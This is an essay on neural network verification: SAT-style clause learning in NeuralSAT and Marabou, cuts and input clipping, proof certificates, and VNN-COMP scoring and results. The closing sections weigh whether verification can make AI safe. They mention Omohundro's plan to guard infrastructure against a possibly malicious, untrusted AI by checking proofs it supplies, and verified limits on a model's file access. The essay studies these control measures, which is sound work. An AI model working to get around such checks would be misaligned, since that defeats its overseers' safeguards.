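NeuralSAT, by Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, is the verifier closest to a CDCL solver. It follows the DPLL(T) design: its SAT part chooses phases, and NeuralSAT tests them using bounds and the optimiser Gurobi. If the chosen phases rule out a violation, NeuralSAT has a conflict and learns a clause requiring at least one of those phases to change.

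The difficulty is in choosing the literals of that clause. Suppose a network has two inputs, v and x, each between −1 and 1, and three neurons with the totals v, x and −x − 0.5. Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for "this neuron is active". A verifier decides p₁ = 1, p₂ = 1 and p₃ = 1, in that order. The last two decisions contradict each other, because they require x to be at least 0 and at most −0.5. A clause that lists every decision is

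(not p₁ or not p₂ or not p₃)

This clause is correct but useless for the rest of the search, because it excludes only the case that the verifier has just discarded. The next case has p₃ = 0, which makes the clause true. The same happens in every other case, because branch and bound only leaves a failed branch by reversing one of its decisions.

A learned clause could help in a new search with different decisions, but not much if it is long, because a clause with k literals excludes only one in 2ᵏ combinations of phases. For 20 literals, that is about one in a million.

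A SAT solver shortens its clauses by following the reason clause of each forced value. A bound has no reason clause, since it adds up contributions from the whole network, so a verifier has to work out which phases the arithmetic used. In the example, x ≥ 0 and −x − 0.5 ≥ 0 add up to −0.5 ≥ 0, which is false. The first neuron doesn't appear in this sum, so the verifier can learn (not p₂ or not p₃) instead. If it later tries p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1, the clause forces p₃ = 0 without any bound computation.

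By Farkas' lemma, whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them is plainly false. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, note that a linear solver can construct the weights as it runs. An inequality with weight 0 isn't used in the contradiction. But the weights aren't unique, and another sum might need fewer phases. The limits on inner neurons may also depend on earlier decisions, so the verifier has to trace those dependencies too.

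In separate 2025 work, the same group derived conflict clauses from such proofs and passed them to a SAT solver. They call this method proof-driven clause learning and reported a two- to threefold improvement over a similar approach.

### Reusing conflicts in later queries

People often run a verifier on many similar queries about one network. Elsaleh and colleagues made Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, keep its conflicts from one query to the next. Reusing a conflict is safe if the new query's input region and forbidden output region both lie within the old ones. If no input in the larger region can produce a violation with a certain combination of phases, no input in the smaller region can either. Conflicts from a smaller region can't safely be reused for a larger one.

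Marabou records the decisions of each failed case as a clause, unless it already has a stronger one, and passes the inherited clauses to the SAT solver CaDiCaL. In each new case, it computes bounds as usual. It then uses CaDiCaL to check, with the phases fixed so far as assumptions, whether the clauses rule out the case or force more phases.

Even clauses that list every decision are useful here, because the SAT solver can combine them. If an earlier search refuted p₁ = 1 with p₂ = 1 and also with p₂ = 0, the two resulting clauses resolve to "not p₁". The new search can then skip the half of the search space where p₁ = 1, however many cases the earlier search needed to rule it out.

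Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on three tasks:

- **Finding the largest safe δ around an input.** If there is a violation at δ = 0.1, the next query might use 0.05, which can inherit every conflict. If 0.05 is safe, the query for 0.075 can inherit conflicts from 0.1 but not from 0.05.
- **Splitting the input region.** Each part inherits the conflicts of the whole.
- **Explaining a classification.** The aim is to find a minimal set of features, such as pixels, that determines the label whatever values the others take. A query that fixes more pixels covers a smaller region, so it can inherit from one that fixes only some of them.

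Reuse made Marabou up to 1.9 times faster than the same verifier without it. Earlier work had instead saved time on related queries by resuming from the last cases of an old search tree.

### Failed branches as linear cuts

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN learns from failures in a different form, through a method called BICCOS that Duo Zhou and colleagues published in 2024. If 1 stands for active and 0 for inactive, the clause (not p₂ or not p₃) is the same as the inequality p₂ + p₃ ≤ 1. In general, suppose a failed case had the neurons in a set A active and those in a set I inactive. Then every possible violation satisfies

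$$\sum_{i \in A} p_i + \sum_{i \in I} (1 - p_i) \le |A| + |I| - 1$$

Such an inequality is called a cut. It can help before the verifier has decided any of the phases in it. The straight lines that replace an undecided ReLU in effect let its phase be a fraction. In the example, this relaxation allows x = −0.2 with p₂ = p₃ = 0.8. The clause can't force either phase yet, because neither is fixed. But the cut excludes this point, because 0.8 + 0.8 is more than 1, and this may tighten the bound.

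A cut that lists every decision is as weak as the corresponding clause. BICCOS therefore scores each neuron on the failed path by its influence on the result and uses the scores to shorten the cut. A shorter cut excludes more combinations of phases. Each cut adds work to later bound computations, so a verifier can't keep them all.

### Restarts, parallel search and portfolios

A CDCL solver loses little when it restarts because it keeps its learned clauses. A plain branch-and-bound verifier would lose its record of the cases it has already discarded, so it needs clauses or cuts before restarts are useful. Rebuilding the trail also requires computing bounds, which is too slow on large networks for a verifier to restart hundreds of times a second.

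Duong, Nguyen and colleagues added restarts and multithreading to NeuralSAT's approach in 2024. BICCOS does something similar to restarting when it searches several trees to collect more cuts.

Parallel search is much easier for verifiers than for SAT solvers, since a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at once. Such batching best suits a search that doesn't learn clauses. If two cases in the same batch fail for the same reason, a clause learned from one comes too late to save work on the other.

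Many verifiers are small portfolios of methods. For example, alpha-beta-CROWN includes a conventional optimiser for small networks. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first samples inputs to look for a violation, then tries increasingly precise methods.

Choosing between verifiers seems to help less than choosing between SAT solvers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 24 benchmarks in the regular track. Other tools solved more queries than alpha-beta-CROWN on only two of them. On one, the margin was a single query. The other has 200 queries about image-recognising transformers. A tool called ACT returned "unsatisfiable" for all 200, while alpha-beta-CROWN solved 123, but ACT's result may not be reliable, for reasons explained below. A portfolio that chose a verifier separately for each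 query could still gain a little more than these totals suggest.

### Fixing phases and shrinking the input region

The most useful preprocessing step is to find neurons whose phase never changes. If the upper bound on a neuron's total input is negative, the neuron is always inactive and the verifier can delete it. If the lower bound is positive, the neuron's output always equals its total input, so the verifier can merge it into the next layer. These neurons resemble the variables that a SAT solver fixes at decision level 0.

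Linhan Li and Nguyen made harder benchmarks by undoing this simplification. Their program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with fewer fixed phases. For example, a neuron whose total z always lies between 1 and 3 is always active. One can replace its output with

$$2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - z)$$

which also equals z, but both new neurons can be in either phase. As with CNF formulas, the difficulty of a query thus depends on how someone writes it down. In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 78% of a benchmark made this way and the French verifier PyRAT 35%, according to Kaulen and colleagues. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 120 queries in a new, smaller version.

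Clip-and-Verify, which the alpha-beta-CROWN team added in 2025, removes parts of the input region during the search. Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, a violation requires f ≤ 0, and bound propagation has shown that

$$f \ge x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$$

Any violation must then have x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5, so neither input can exceed 0.5. In relaxed clipping, the verifier shrinks the region to a quarter of its area and computes tighter limits for every neuron. Complete clipping also uses the inequality when it computes the limits. For a neuron with the total x₁ + x₂ − 0.6, the smaller region alone gives an upper limit of 0.4, but the inequality lowers it to −0.1, so the neuron must be inactive.

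Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists figures for two VNN-COMP benchmarks in *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP* and *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP*. The lsnc benchmark covers the stability of a controller for a small drone, and nn4sys covers networks used in databases and video streaming.

| Method | lsnc: cases | lsnc: time | nn4sys: cases | nn4sys: time |
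|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN without clipping | 142.3 million | 115 s | 4.4 million | 1,581 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 92.4 million | 99 s | 2.7 million | 1,194 s |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million | 84 s | 2.1 million | 2,846 s |

All three versions verified the same number of properties. On lsnc, complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each remaining case took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it halved the number of cases but took 80% longer. Chaff's developers judged branching rules by running time rather than by the number of decisions, and clipping should be judged by running time too.

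### Proof certificates

An input that violates the property is an easily checked certificate for "satisfiable". For "unsatisfiable", Isac and colleagues use a proof tree with the same splits as the search. Each leaf gives weights for adding its inequalities together to get a false one. A checker confirms that every split covers both phases and then computes the sum at each leaf. This checker mostly adds up inequalities, whereas a DRAT checker repeats unit propagation.

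The proofs also contain lemmas, because linear sums can't express everything a verifier deduces about a ReLU. For example, if a neuron's total is at most 7 and its output is at most 5, the total must also be at most 5, because a total above 5 would produce an output above 5. The verifier derives many such limits in case they are useful, and each one needs its own proof, which makes the certificates extremely large.

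Most of these lemmas may be unnecessary. Whenever the verifier refutes a leaf, the method of Isac and colleagues checks the coefficients in the false sum. A variable with a positive coefficient contributes only its upper limit, and one with a negative coefficient only its lower limit. The method keeps the lemmas that supplied those limits, along with any lemmas they depend on, and deletes the rest. A further step searches for a smaller set of dependencies.

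Depending on the benchmark, the best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to verification time. Deleting lemmas during the search also saves memory.

A checker that uses exact fractions can catch both rounding errors and programming errors in the verifier. But it certifies the network only as a mathematical function. The program people run rounds its results, so it may behave differently very close to the edge of the forbidden region.

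### Wrong answers

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, began in 2020. It uses the ONNX format for networks and VNN-LIB for queries. The first version of VNN-LIB had no precise syntax, so every team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can express queries about several networks at once.

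A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so answering raises a tool's expected score only if the answer is at least 94% likely to be right. However, a tool's score on a benchmark can't fall below zero, so once errors have brought it to zero, further errors don't lower it. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept "unsatisfiable" unless another tool produces a valid violating input. The first SAT competitions had the same weakness.

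Scoring in 2025 used two rules. The strict rule counted an input as a violation only if it broke the property, with no tolerance for error, when the network was run again. The other rule allowed a discrepancy of one millionth, and was added because the same input sometimes gave slightly different outputs on different hardware. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first.

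The choice of rule changed the verdict on hundreds of answers:

- The alpha-beta-CROWN team had built 50 queries with a hidden violation in each. NeuralSAT answered "unsatisfiable" to 12 of them and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, to 18. Both earned points for these answers under the strict rule and lost 150 for each under the tolerant one.
- NNV won a benchmark of 200 image queries under the strict rule by answering "unsatisfiable" to 190. The tolerant rule counted 19 of these as wrong and reduced its score to zero. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.
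- SobolBox, which samples the network and doesn't guarantee its "unsatisfiable" answers, had 21 errors on a sentence-classification benchmark under the strict rule and 403 under the tolerant one.

The organisers tried a compromise in 2026. The input must now lie exactly within the allowed region, but the tool still gets its points if the output misses the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001. In that case, the input doesn't count as evidence against other tools' "unsatisfiable" answers.

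This doesn't help when nobody finds a violation. The team that proposed the transformer benchmark had removed most queries for which a standard attack found a violation, and it warns that the benchmark may not reveal incorrect verifiers. ACT's 200 "unsatisfiable" answers therefore went unchallenged, although ten of its answers on other benchmarks were marked wrong.

Some penalties result from faulty output rather than a wrong verdict. Agate, a new tool, received 955 penalties in 2026, which its developer attributes to a late bug in the code that writes out violating inputs. Proof certificates would make it possible to check "unsatisfiable" answers, and the organisers hope to require them eventually.

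### Competition results in 2025 and 2026

Each benchmark is worth up to 100 points, so the maximum total was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026.

| Tool | 2025, strict | 2025, tolerant | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | did not enter | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 1,725.5 |

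NeuralSAT came second in 2025 under both rules, and its developers say it needs no tuning for individual benchmarks. Under the strict rule it solved 2,437 queries, 5% fewer than alpha-beta-CROWN, but it was further behind on the larger image networks.

In July 2026 NeuralSAT fell to fourth place, with 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid violating input. Of these, 86 were on the sentence-classification benchmark, where it had made no errors the year before. Its entry lists the same code version in both years, so the stricter check on violating inputs may explain many of these penalties. If the organisers had treated all 94 answers as unsolved, NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,866 and come third.

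Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University wrote Vibecheck, the runner-up, in two months using the coding agent Claude Code. It combines bound propagation, slopes optimised as in alpha-beta-CROWN, a conventional optimiser and branch and bound on a graphics processor. They don't mention clause learning in their description of it. Ladner and colleagues recorded no wrong answers for it in the regular track.

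The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, in the image classifier VGG-16. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, as it is for CNF formulas. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 18 queries about VGG-16, some of which allow only one pixel to change. But it solved only 38 of 60 queries about much smaller image classifiers. The organisers had selected these queries partly because the same verifier had failed to solve them within 1,000 seconds. The transformers in the benchmark have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters.

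One benchmark, sat-relu, consists of SAT problems. Edoardo Manino translated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks with one hidden layer, in much the same way as the proof that neural network verification is NP-complete. Each formula has between 2 and 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Because the right answers are known, the benchmark can expose incorrect verifiers.

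NeuralSAT and alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 100 formulas in both years, and Vibecheck and a branch-and-bound tool called Bright also solved them all in 2026. PyRAT found every satisfying assignment in both years but proved unsatisfiability for only 9 of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas in 2025 and 39 in 2026. DPLL solvers could already solve formulas this small in the 1990s, so these formulas are too easy to show whether clause learning gives NeuralSAT an advantage.

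### Better bounds or better search?

Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex needed about 110 hours to prove one property for 41 of the 45 networks. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN answered all 186 standard queries about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per query, many of them in about two seconds.

Most of the improvement since 2020 seems to come from faster and tighter bounds. In the comparison by Kaulen and colleagues and in the 2026 one, the organisers reach the same conclusion about the leading tools, which combine bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. The Beta-CROWN experiment is more direct evidence. Replacing linear programs with optimised bounds prevented most of the timeouts, partly because of graphics processors, while a better rule for choosing neurons prevented only a few more.

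Bounds without search are not enough, though. SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal entry in 2026, looks for a violation with a standard attack, then computes CROWN bounds with optimised slopes and stops without an answer if they don't settle the query. It proved 544 properties in the regular track, against 1,982 for alpha-beta-CROWN. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and lacks other refinements, so splitting doesn't explain the whole difference, but it clearly matters a great deal.

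The evidence for SAT-style learning is weaker. The measured gains are at most threefold, and they come from comparisons with similar verifiers rather than with the fastest ones. A clause saves more time when each case requires solving a linear program than when a graphics processor handles thousands of cases at once. Vibecheck's result shows that a verifier can beat NeuralSAT without relying on clause learning. BICCOS and Clip-and-Verify may better indicate how the two approaches will combine, since both turn what the search has found into inequalities that tighten later bounds.

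Competition results are a crude measure of progress because the organisers draw new queries each year. On one set of image classifiers, alpha-beta-CROWN went from 129 solved queries out of 200 in 2025 to 160 in 2026. NeuralSAT, whose listed code was the same in both years, went from 112 to 137, so most of alpha-beta-CROWN's apparent progress probably came from easier queries. On another set, NeuralSAT fell from 153 to 136 while alpha-beta-CROWN rose from 175 to 177, which suggests that alpha-beta-CROWN improved by more than its two additional solved queries would indicate.

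## How far the comparison between SAT and network verification holds

Network verification now has standard file formats, a yearly contest and several open-source tools, much as SAT solving did in the early 2000s. It is tempting to expect the same outcome. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. SAT is NP-complete, and solvers became practical anyway.
2. They did so because formulas from practice have structure that cheap methods can exploit.
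3. Verification queries have such structure too, or developers can train networks to have it.
4. People can write down the properties that matter as formulas.

So sustained engineering should make the verification of important networks routine.

Parts of this argument are easy to find. Elsaleh and colleagues write that NP-completeness "hinders scalability", but they justify reusing conflicts partly because similar techniques have "proven successful in SAT and SMT solving", which doesn't commit them to the argument's conclusion. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who wants critical systems to come with safety proofs, goes further. He wrote on LessWrong that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because "we are designing our systems so that they can be verified".

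### Was SAT a lucky case?

People cite SAT because its solvers became practical, so we should also look at other problems for which practical solvers once seemed just as likely.

Quantified Boolean formulas, the closest relative of SAT formulas, add "for every" and "there is" to the variables. For example, "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)" is true, because y can always be the opposite of x. With the quantifiers swapped, it is false, because no single y works for both values of x. Such formulas can express whether a player has a winning strategy, or whether a controller can cope with every disturbance. In the early 2000s, researchers similar to those working on SAT applied similar methods to these formulas. They adapted clause learning and held contests, but their solvers never became an everyday industrial tool the way SAT solvers did. The comparison is imperfect,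 because the problem is probably harder than SAT in the worst case.

Factoring is probably easier than SAT in the worst case, since most researchers doubt that it is NP-complete. Yet with the number field sieve, the standard method for large numbers, going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the work by roughly a billion. Most whole numbers have structure that a fast method can exploit, as about 88% have a prime factor below 100. The numbers used in cryptography lack such structure because people choose them to be hard to factor.

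So the difficulty of an instance depends partly on who produced it and why. Chip designers want modular circuits that they can understand and repair, which may make their formulas easy to solve as a side effect. Cryptographers want formulas that are hard to solve. Ordinary training optimizes a network for accuracy, without regard to how easy the network will be to verify.

Integer programming, the problem of finding whole numbers that satisfy linear constraints, is a more encouraging case. It is also NP-complete, yet commercial optimisers such as Gurobi routinely solve large practical instances. One can write a ReLU query as an integer program, with a 0/1 variable for each undecided neuron. But Gurobi solved only three of the eight simple queries in the Reluplex test, so its success in scheduling and logistics did not automatically carry over to networks.

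Slow progress so far isn't much evidence against the forecast, either. GRASP came 34 years after DPLL, and Reluplex is only nine years old.

### Forecasting without an explanation

Industrial formulas evidently have some structure that CDCL exploits, but backdoors, treewidth and communities each explain only part of its success. If small treewidth fully explained it, we could measure the treewidth of verification queries and predict how hard they would be to solve. Without a full explanation, the claim that industrial formulas have exploitable structure adds little to the observation that solvers are fast on them.

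The known failures of SAT solvers may be a better guide. CDCL struggles with multipliers, and a network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, although its multiplications are easier because one of the two numbers is a fixed weight. Chip engineers got around the problem by checking multipliers with algebra. Network verifiers similarly leave the arithmetic to bound propagation, and better bounds have helped them more than clause learning has. If the comparison holds here, it suggests that network verification will need its own methods and will gain less from those it borrows from SAT.

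Network verification has one useful measurement that SAT lacks, which is the number of neurons, k, whose phases are still undecided after bound propagation has fixed as many as it can. These neurons form a strong backdoor, because a linear program can settle the query for each combination of their phases. The smallest backdoor of a CNF formula is hard to compute, but finding this set takes no extra computation. If k is 15, the verifier needs at most 32,768 linear programs. If k is 1,000, we learn much less, because good bounds may or may not discard nearly all the cases in large groups.

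### Dense weights and training for verifiability

In the processor check that made Chaff famous, a clause had 2.5 literals on average and a variable occurred about ten times. In a fully connected network with 1,000 neurons per layer, by contrast, each neuron depends on all 1,000 in the previous layer. Nobody divided the network into modules or documented what each neuron is for.

We can see how this leads to undecided phases by looking at one neuron in the first layer. Let z₀ be its total for the original input, and let each input change by at most δ. The total then stays within

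$$z_0 \pm \delta \sum_i |w_i|$$

and the phase is undecided if this range includes values on both sides of 0. Take a 784-pixel image and weights with an average size of 0.05. The sum is 39.2, so with δ = 0.01 the total can move by about 0.4, and with δ = 0.1 by about 4. The second figure may be enough to leave most neurons undecided. Later layers start from these ranges and widen them further.

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to train the network so that its weights are small or its totals stay away from 0. In interval training, developers compute interval bounds for each training example and penalise the network if the bounds allow a wrong label. The option of retraining is the best reason to think that the comparison with SAT could be too pessimistic, because a chip company can't retrain its formulas. The competition already includes such networks. One benchmark described by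 Kaulen and colleagues contains networks with the same architecture, seven layers of 250 neurons, trained in the ordinary way, with intervals, and with a related method based on sets.

A suitable architecture can help even more. A "two-level lattice" network computes several linear functions of its input, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minimums. To prove that the output never exceeds c, a verifier only has to solve one linear program per group, which checks whether all the group's functions can exceed c at the same input. The competition includes such networks with up to 64 groups. Written out as ordinary layers, they have as many as 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but a specialised verifier can check this property by solving at most 64 linear programs.

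Those networks have just two inputs, though, and nobody knows how to build a competitive language model this way. Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less capable. On CIFAR-10, a standard image classification test with ten classes, the two small transformers in the 2025 competition label about 60% and 62% of images correctly, while ordinary classifiers have long exceeded 95%. The alpha-beta-CROWN team made the transformers shallow and narrow and replaced one of their standard components to make verification feasible. Their small size probably explains much of the gap, as does their training against adversarial changes. The transformer trained partly with intervals was the more accurate of the two, but it also had an extra layer and was trained on smaller changes, so we can't tell from these two how much interval training reduces accuracy.

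A developer will accept a loss of accuracy in a controller that must not crash an aircraft, but a company is much less likely to accept it in a product that competes with other companies' unverified models.

### The size of verified networks

These are some of the networks in the competition and the properties that verifiers try to prove about them:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
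| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | same label throughout a box around a sentence's variants |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | correct advice in given flight situations |
| Image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | same label if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | same label under small changes to the image |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | same label if between one and all of the pixels change |

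The developers of the strongest language models don't publish how many parameters their models have. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with downloadable weights in 2025, has about a trillion. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger transformer in the table.

VGG-16 owes its place partly to the property being verified, which covers only a small input region. The network's first layer has about 3.2 million neurons, each connected to a 3 × 3 patch of the image, so changing one pixel affects at most 576 of them. The effect spreads in later layers, but a verifier starts with the phase of almost every first-layer neuron already fixed. Proving such a property is weak evidence that a verifier can handle larger input regions.

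Language models pose bigger problems for verification than their size. Computing interval bounds takes only about as much arithmetic as running the network twice, so a company could do it for a trillion parameters, but the bounds loosen so quickly with depth that they would almost certainly be useless. The inputs are also a problem, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and these don't fill a small region around a central one. A model also produces its answer one token at a time and reads each token back in before producing the next. Verifying a 500-token answer would therefore be like bounded model checking with the whole network copied at each of 500 steps, compared with only 14 steps in Chaff's processor check.

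The sentence classifier is an example of what verification can do with language today. It is supposed to recognise, for instance, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. The benchmark's designers generate variants of each sentence by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. A second model, Sentence-BERT, turns every variant into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box that contains all the variants. A proof covers the small classifier but not Sentence-BERT. A rephrasing that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and most points inside it probably don't correspond to any sentence. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems, which seems more realistic than verifying the larger systems.

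### Can people write down the properties that matter?

Chip designers had specifications before they had good solvers. They wanted to check that two circuits agreed, or that a circuit never reached a forbidden state, and both properties are easy to express in clauses. The "clear of conflict" property is similar. Robustness is more of a stand-in, because the real requirement is that the network should recognise a 3 whenever a person would, and a limit on pixel changes captures only part of that requirement.

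Some proposals go much further. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people can control advanced AI only if the systems around it provably meet safety requirements. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a framework with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate.

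Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build such a world model for the threats that matter most. His *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified that the software would not fail because of its own bugs but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk, according to one analysis. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

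Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Collecting the data would also be a problem. A map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that resolution would need a million times as much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds called the biological proposals "a thousand years of progress in microbiology being asked for".

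One reader objected that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than the proposals make. The proposals mention DNA synthesisers that can't produce *certain* pathogens, which only requires comparing each order with a list. People could probably prove that ordinary software property, but it is a much weaker guarantee because it doesn't cover a new virus or fragments ordered from several machines.

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but described a narrower goal of protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. People would use software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak keys. An untrusted AI could design these systems if it also supplied proofs, which a small trusted program would check. He added that physics already has a complete theory of everyday phenomena, so formal models are possible in principle. Another reader replied that engineers use measurements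 to fill the gaps between levels of description. For example, someone who knew only quantum field theory could not work out how water freezes under pressure.

An example from the same discussion shows a limit of formal specification, even for pure software. One can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But to state that it never triggers an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet, through a series of innocent-looking requests, we would need a description of every system the program might reach, including bugs that nobody has found. "Never causes harm" is difficult to specify for the same reason, but on a much larger scale.

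I therefore think the premise about specifications holds for a network with a narrow job, where the inputs and outputs have a fixed meaning. It fails for most of what worries people about general-purpose models, and a faster verifier wouldn't change that.

Chip verification has always had this limit too. Engineers prove properties of a design, but they still have to test each manufactured chip for faults.

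Dickson raises another problem, which chips share only in part. Even a correct proof applies to one particular machine, and users can't easily tell whether the machine they are using matches the one that was verified. Users of an online chatbot can't inspect the network at all, and the company may replace it at any time.

### Proofs written by AI

AI could speed up the engineering that the forecast depends on. A coding agent helped write Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 comparison by Ladner and colleagues, and language models have also improved SAT solvers. If this continues, verifiers may not take decades to mature. But faster code won't help much where the bounds are too loose to be useful or nobody can state the property to be verified.

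AI can also write proofs directly, without a SAT solver or a verifier. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected this to make formal verification much cheaper. If a language model makes up an invalid proof, a small proof checker rejects it and the model can try again.

Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported a large example, a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved that programs built from 123 open-source libraries can't crash. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it fails. The proofs cover 239 of these tests and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash,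 memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, which rely on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory.

Bounded model checking would have to unroll such a program step by step, which is hopeless for inputs of that length. A proof assistant also supports induction, which can cover every input length in one proof. Suppose a loop reads byte number i of an n-byte input, starting at i = 0 and stopping when i reaches n. At the start, i is between 0 and n. Whenever the loop reads a byte, i is less than n, so the byte exists, and after adding 1, i is still at most n.

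The October proofs are about ordinary programs, not neural networks. A programmer usually has a reason to think a loop is safe, and a proof can spell out that reason. A network's weights come from training, so even if the network behaves well, there may be no short explanation of why. An AI could still search for useful lemmas about a particular network, but the October proofs are no evidence that it would find any.

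Tegmark has suggested turning networks into programs before verifying them. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes an automated method that examined a network trained to add numbers and produced Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. His group then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof covers the code, not the network, so people would have to run the code instead or prove that the two always agree, which is another network verification problem. It is unclear whether a language model's abilities would fit into code that anyone could specify, let alone verify.

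The October project also had an unusual advantage because the fuzz tests already defined what counted as a failure. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck generally moves to specifications and models. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but Dickson made much the same prediction two years earlier. Tests of language models often rely on a person or another model to judge the answers, which leaves no precise property to prove in a proof assistant. One could specify that a certain classifier never flags the output, but the guarantee would then be only as good as the classifier.

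Proofs can also mislead in more mundane ways. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that a reader can trust the checked proof but still has to examine the definitions, the model of the machine and the checker. The project with Theorem produced a billion lines of Rocq, so the part people must read by hand needs to be as small as possible. The blog post *log who watches the watchers* describes how Claude spent a night fuzzing a compression library verified in Lean. In more than 105 million runs, it found a memory bug in Lean's runtime, the software that executes Lean programs, which the library's proofs did not cover.

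Even so, the October proofs make Omohundro's narrower plan look more realistic than it did in 2024. He cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis suggests they were not too optimistic. Developers could now try to verify the software that surrounds a language model, such as the program that controls which files it can open. Hatfield-Dodds supports building verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of the AI itself. A proof about file permissions would hold even if the model were malicious, but it wouldn't stop the model from giving bad advice to an authorized user.
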